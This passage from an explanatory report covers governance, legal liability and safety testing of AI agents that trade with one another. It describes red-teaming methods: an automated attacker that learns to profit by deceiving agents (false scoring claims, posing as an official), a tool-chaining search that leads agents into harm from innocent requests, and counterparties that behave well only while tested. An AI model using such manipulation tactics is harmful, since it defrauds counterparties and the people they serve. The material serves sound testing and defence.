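The unknown towing firm doesn't belong to any marketplace that the insurer uses. For such cases, Reid and colleagues propose polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies set standards or run services in the same field. The insurer's agent would look for peers that follow the same standards, check that they do, and deal with them through services that both trust. One body might maintain the message format, another the identity standard, and a third the list of licensed towing firms.

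This suits the internet, where no single body could write rules for every country and trade. Firms can also leave a badly run standard for a better one. Some of the institutions already exist:

- The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025, is the home of MCP and now also of A2A.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST does not regulate companies, so adoption is voluntary.
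- The Australian government's report by Reid and colleagues describes gaps that policymakers might need to fill, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to any action.

Neither MCP nor A2A settles who pays for the windscreens.

A larger weakness of voluntary standards is that the parties most likely to cause harm have the least reason to adopt them. Even well-meaning firms may find restraint expensive, because a firm that tells its agents to hold back loses out to competitors that don't. In GovSim, a simulation that Reid and colleagues cite, language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have sustained it.

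Fishing and farming communities have sometimes avoided this outcome by monitoring use, enforcing quotas and punishing repeat offenders more severely. A voluntary body can monitor its members and expel them, but an expelled firm may keep operating outside it. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise a shared identity system for agents. No such body had taken on this role by August 2026.

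### Who has to honour an agent's deal?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The insurer therefore can't escape the windscreen order merely because no employee saw it. It would have to argue that the two firms meant different things, or that the supplier knew the agent lacked authority.

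A company can't easily shift responsibility to its software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 after the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

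A Singapore case comes closer to two agents dealing with each other. In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, which had gained from them, sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that Quoine had no right to cancel them. The majority judged whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake by considering what its programmer had known and intended.

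That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules. An LLM agent may invent a bargaining tactic mid-conversation, so courts can learn much less from its developer's state of mind. They might instead ask what the deployer should have foreseen and whether it noticed the mistake before relying on the deal.

### May a website keep agents out?

The main case on this question is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In October 2025 a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and demanded that it stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued the following month. It alleged that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and ignored requests to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

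A district court in California sided with Amazon at first and temporarily banned Comet from the site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the court found an agent may break the law by entering a user's account against the website operator's wishes, even with the user's permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the ban in March 2026 and lifted it on 4 August.

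The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges reasoned that the law applies to people and organisations, while the assistant is only a tool. On the facts before them, the user was therefore the one accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They found Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law equally unlikely to succeed.

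The judges considered only whether Amazon was likely to win and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as a claim for damages. They wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether this leaves users exposed to legal claims instead. He also expects courts to examine how much a provider does itself, with no clear line at which the provider becomes responsible.

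On 10 September the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon then relied more on contract law. It blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a message that unauthorised agents violate the conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, the latest reported step in the case.

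For now, the operator of an American website can try to block agents by technical means and forbid them in the site's terms, but the anti-hacking laws are a weak basis for suing the company behind an agent like Comet, at least in the western states. The insurer could ban personal agents too, but it might have to enforce the ban against its own customers. The ruling doesn't decide who pays if a customer's agent files a false claim by mistake, because it concerns only who "accessed" a computer.

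### Who should bear the loss?

The simplest proposal is to hold deployers liable for what their agents do. A deployer chooses the agent, writes its instructions and decides how much it may spend without approval. Nobody can usefully fine or dismiss an agent, so a person or company has to answer for it. Liability also gives the insurer a reason to install the limits from the previous section. The main objection is that neither deployer in the windscreen case could have found the fault by testing its own agent. A private user may understand even less about what an agent is doing, and may have no money to pay for the damage.

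Platforms are better placed to prevent such mistakes. A marketplace handles the messages from both sides, so it can define terms, delay large orders and suspend a compromised agent. Amazon's complaints about Muse show why a platform might want these powers. Amazon told Constantin's sources that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, while Meta maintains that the agent can't see them. But a duty to police agents could also become an excuse to exclude competitors. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the dispute in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Platforms also can't prevent mistakes outside them, and the towing firm on the open internet may not use one.

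If one flaw in a model causes thousands of agents to obey the same malicious message, it makes little sense to sue each deployer separately. Deployers can't inspect the model's training, and often only the developer can correct it. Yet the developer doesn't know what permissions each deployer grants or what "place order" means in each deployer's software. With a better model, the agent might have asked for clarification, but the two firms' definitions would still have conflicted. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't recall the copies.

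European law is moving partway towards holding developers liable. By 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product, so people can claim for certain harms from defective software without proving negligence. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury or damage to private property, so a company that has bought 40 unwanted windscreens would still have to rely on its contract.

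Shared infrastructure, such as an identity service, an incident database and an agreed way to halt a spreading attack, would help every firm, including those that paid nothing towards it. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others pay, which is a good argument for public funding. But governments can be slow, a public registry could become a gatekeeper, and hostile agents may never register. Better infrastructure also doesn't compensate anyone after a loss.

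The four proposals suit different failures, so lawmakers don't have to choose only one. Deployers are the natural first choice to hold responsible for ordinary deals, because contract law already does so and they can buy insurance or negotiate terms with their vendors. A marketplace that sets the vocabulary could share the loss if its definitions are unclear, and a developer could pay for a defect that deployers couldn't detect. But no private contract can authorise someone to halt an attack across many platforms by interrupting the business of firms that never signed it. That power would probably need legislation that limits who may use it and for how long, and specifies who compensates the firms if the alarm was false.

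## How can safety be tested when future counterparties are unknown?

An insurer that may have to pay for its agent's mistakes has good reason to test the agent before using it. But the insurer can't test it with every agent it will deal with next year, because some don't exist yet and others belong to people who would never take part in a test.

Tests can measure how often an agent fails with a particular group of counterparties, and automated attackers can find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Neither method can show how often the agent will fail with kinds of counterparty it has not been tested against.

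### What 300 successful tests prove

Suppose the insurer's agent negotiates with the agents of 300 garages chosen at random from a marketplace, and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.99% and is smaller for any higher p. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

This applies only to the kinds of counterparty in the sample. Suppose 2% of the counterparties the agent meets in real use are of an untested kind that always causes a failure. The upper bound is then

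0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0099 = 0.0297, or about 3%.

Running more tests of the same kind barely lowers it.

| Tests without a failure | Bound for the kinds tested | Bound if 2% are of the untested kind |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 2.97% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 2.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the insurer tests against only 10 agents, 30 times each, and the result depends entirely on which agent it faces, it has effectively run 10 tests and the bound is 26%. If the partner is always a copy of the insurer's own agent, there is effectively one test and the bound is 95%, which is almost useless. Most real cases fall in between, because the same two agents can get different results on different days. Copies can also succeed for reasons that don't apply to strangers, such as the shared signalling habits in the guessing games described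 earlier.

Dishonest counterparties also do not arrive at random, because a fraudster can keep choosing the kind of negotiation in which a trick works, even if that kind was rare in the tests.

### Partners that the developer has never seen

One improvement is to hide some of the test partners from the people building the agent. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that did this. Teams had two months to improve their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents from 25 teams on 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners.

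The scenarios came from five settings, including haggling between fruit merchants, a strike, and friends choosing a pub. In some scenarios, copies of the tested agent made up most of the group. In others, the tested agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits. Most partners were willing to cooperate, but the organisers included some uncooperative ones to test whether the agents would let themselves be exploited.

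The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five did clearly better than the organisers' baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests they had fitted the agents too closely to those scenarios.

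Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the test design is still useful. The insurer could have one team build its agent and another build the test partners, including whole categories of partner that the first team didn't use. For example, the first team might improve the agent using garages and parts suppliers, and the second might then test it on towing firms. A large drop in performance would suggest that the agent may also do badly with other unfamiliar partners. A small drop would be only modest evidence of safety, because the second team can build only partners it can imagine. Reid and colleagues also note that tests with simulated counterparties depend heavily on the tester's assumptions about how other companies build their agents.

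### An opponent that learns to make money

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, rely less on the tester's imagination. They have a program search for any tactic that makes money from the agent:

1. The search starts with a few prompts for an attacker running on GPT-5.2.
2. The program writes several variants of each prompt.
3. Each variant plays against the target agent several times.
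4. The program keeps the variants with the highest average profit and repeats the process.

The attacker has no list of known tricks, and nobody has to decide whether a message is malicious.

In one of their four games, two players divide 100 points. If they agree, 30 points are deducted from each player's share, leaving a total profit of 40 points. If they don't agree, both get 0. The researchers played 20 games in each condition. They also had each target read records of its worst losses and write a short list of rules for itself, which they added to its prompt. The table shows average profits.

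| Target | Attacker, before search | Attacker, after search | Target, after search | Target, with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the players split the profit about evenly, so all six targets would have looked competent in an ordinary test. Afterwards, all six lost money on average, although they could have refused every deal and lost nothing. The two averages imply that GPT-5.2 made a deal in about 13 of the 20 games and lost about 20 points per deal, even though it seems to have resisted the attacker best if one looks only at the attacker's profit.

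In one conversation, the attacker claimed that a player's profit was the total minus that player's share, so a smaller share was better. In an auction game, it posed as an official and warned that the system would reduce any bid above 3 to zero. Most of its messages looked more like hard bargaining or routine notices than prompt injections, so a filter for hidden instructions might miss them. The Wikipedia tactics described earlier, which nobody had adapted to the target, rarely caused GPT-5.1 a loss, but they were used in a different game.

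With the added rules, the targets no longer took a loss on average against the same attacker, but none got even half of the 20 points that an even split would have given them. A real fraudster would also search again for an attack that works. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the rules usually still worked against a newly trained attacker, though a minority of cases needed more rounds of attack and correction.

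This method gives a minimum for the possible harm, since it shows what an attacker can take after a certain amount of practice, and a more patient attacker might take more. The method also needs a result that software can score, which is easy when the harm is an overpriced windscreen but harder when it is a leaked medical record.

### Searching for harm across many services

Some failures can happen without a hostile negotiator. Suppose an employee asks an agent to email this week's internal report to the client contact named in a shared document. The agent opens the document, looks up the contact, exports the report and sends it, all of which it is allowed to do. But if someone has tampered with the document, the report may go to an outsider.

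In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for combinations like this. It lists what each tool needs before it can run, what the tool changes and what harm it could cause. It links two tools if the first can supply something the second needs. It then starts from a tool that could cause harm, such as one that shares files, and follows the links backwards to find a route to it. Next, it writes a harmless request that could lead an agent along that route. If the agent causes harm, the program tries similar routes with other tools. If something blocks the agent, the program changes the earlier steps to get past the obstacle.

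The researchers tested four agents in a simulation of 30 services with 914 tools, using 250 scenarios for each agent. A scenario counted as harmful only if two judging models both found that the agent had caused harm and that the user's requests were innocent. The table compares the results with those of STAC, an earlier method.

| Agent's model | Harmful scenarios, X-AgentRed | Harmful scenarios, STAC | Share of tools used, X-AgentRed |
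|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 6.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 14.0% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 9.6% | 37.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 12.4% | 43.8% |

These failure rates come from scenarios designed to cause harm, so they don't measure how often the agents fail in everyday use. They also depend on the testing method. GLM-5.2 looked slightly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol under STAC but much less safe under X-AgentRed, so a company that used only one method could choose the wrong model. The rates also depend on how many judges must find harm. If one had been enough, the X-AgentRed rates would have been 15 to 30 percentage points higher.

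Jung and colleagues designed the program for services that change over time, but they tested it only once, on a fixed set of services. In principle, when the insurer connects a new service, the program could add the new tools and look for routes through them. It might still miss some, since each agent used fewer than half of the available tools during the tests. Failing to find a harmful route is therefore only weak evidence of safety, although finding one is strong evidence of a problem.

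### Joint exercises between organisations

If two companies test their agents together, each company can test against the other's real instructions, tools and definitions instead of guessing at them. Such a test could have revealed that the insurer and its windscreen supplier meant different things by "place order". Reid and colleagues propose requiring companies under shared rules to take part in joint tests, in an isolated environment that records what happens and shares the results.

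Public bodies jointly ran the largest published exercises so far. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one with nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the European Commission and the United Kingdom. One part tested cybersecurity, and the other covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In the second part, two models attempted 158 tasks, which the participants had translated from English into eight other languages. Two other models judged the results, and human reviewers checked how often their own judgments differed from the models'.

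The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, such as how to translate a tool without changing the task. This is useful because two organisations can't compare failure rates if they count failures differently. But the participants all tested the same models, no company's agent interacted with another's, and the tools were simulated. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) identified this July 2025 exercise as the network's third and found no published exercise after it.

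Microsoft's live platform came closer to having agents deal with unknown parties, but a single company ran it. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a British research programme with nearly £50 million in funding, may provide a more open test. It plans an arena where teams' agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA first planned to open the arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027.

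A joint exercise can show whether particular agents work together under particular rules. But the companies that take part are probably more careful than average, so a good result may not apply to the others.

### Counterparties that behave well only during the test

A dishonest supplier can join an exercise, behave perfectly, and start cheating when real money is involved. Reid and colleagues point out that a single example can prove an agent is able to do something. But if the agent has a reason to hide an ability, no practical number of tests can prove the ability is absent. Joint exercises are therefore much better at finding honest misunderstandings than at identifying fraudsters.

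The insurer has less need to know a supplier's intentions if it tests its own defences. Reid and colleagues recommend containment testing, in which people take the place of the agent's model and try to get past the agent's limits. Suppose the testers have full control of the insurer's purchasing agent and still can't pay more than $50 or open a customer's file. Then a supplier that completely deceives the model shouldn't be able to either. This is the only test described here whose result doesn't depend on a sample of counterparties, because it assumes the model has already failed. But the testers may overlook a way around the limits, and the test doesn't cover bad deals within the $50 limit.

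### Agents that change the world they were tested in

A test also goes out of date as other people respond to the agent. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent passes a test in which it competes with a handful of others for reservations. Six months later, the unchanged agent may do worse because dozens of agents compete for the same places, respond faster, and have learned new strategies.

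Something similar could happen to the insurer. Before it deploys its purchasing agent, suppliers have no reason to care about a $50 limit. If they later notice the limit, they may start pricing cheap parts just below it. A test using last year's quotes would not reveal this.

Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with its own earlier performance and regularly updating the test environment. The insurer needs both checks to tell whether the agent or its suppliers have changed. If results get worse on a fixed set of old quotes, the agent itself has probably changed, perhaps because of a model update. If they get worse only on recent quotes, the suppliers have probably changed. The insurer also needs to repeat the search for profitable attacks, because the attackers in that search learned to beat an earlier version of the agent.

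### Simulated customers are too easy

Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

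The simulated customers were more patient, more polite and better organised than the people. Of the people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, whereas a person might write only "I need help with a return" and wait for questions. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study made it match them less closely overall.

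Automatic scoring caused further errors. Of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, the human participants considered 71% successful. Of those it scored as successes, they considered a third to be failures or only partial successes.

Simulated tests can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people, so subtracting a few points from every result would not correct them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, running on GPT-4o, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. Some of this difference may be chance, because the study used those same simulated runs to choose the hardest tasks. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded only 39% of the time.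 It also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) than with speakers of Standard American English (51%), and the simulations were less accurate at predicting its results with the first group.

Participants in both studies were playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently from them. Simulators are still useful for repeating a test cheaply and comparing many versions of an agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then checking whether the agents still rank in the same order. The insurer should recruit those people from all the groups it serves.

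### What a test report should state

A single failure rate leaves out most of what a manager needs to know. The table uses invented figures to show what a more useful report on the insurer's purchasing agent might contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Partner population | A random sample of 300 suppliers' agents from one marketplace in November 2026, with none from outside it |
| Attacker's resources | None in the ordinary test; in a second test, an automated attacker with 1,000 practice negotiations |
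| Failure rate, with 95% interval | The agent overpaid by more than 20% in 6 of 300 ordinary negotiations (2%, interval 1% to 4%) and 90 of 300 attacked ones (30%, interval 25% to 35%) |
| Harm per failure | $12 on average and $50 at most |
| Expiry date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the insurer changes the model, instructions or tools |

If the insurer makes 10,000 purchases a year, it can expect to lose about $2,400 to ordinary overcharging. If every supplier used the trained attacker, the insurer would lose about $36,000. Averaging the two failure rates would hide this difference. The report should also include the largest possible harm, because a rare failure that exposes a thousand customers' records can matter more than hundreds of small overpayments.

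Reports of safety tests can easily leave out the attackers' resources. Gray Swan (2025), which runs contests for attacking AI models, reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Only 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but a determined attacker can make hundreds. A report should therefore state how many attempts the attackers had, what they knew about the agent and whether they could learn from their failures.

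The expiry date is a matter of judgement, but it should come sooner in a market where new agents appear every week than in one with a few long-standing suppliers.

After deployment, the insurer can also use the description of the partner population to decide when an employee should step in. If a supplier's agent doesn't resemble anything in the test, the insurer's agent can refer the purchase to an employee. This would remove much of the danger from the untested 2%, as long as the insurer's agent recognises them. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company might treat an agent somewhat like an apprentice, gathering evidence about its work over time instead of relying on one test before deployment. The insurer could start with a $50 limit and raise it after several months without serious problems. It would then need to test again at the higher limit, because a supplier with no reason to cheat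 for $50 may have a reason to if the limit is $5,000.
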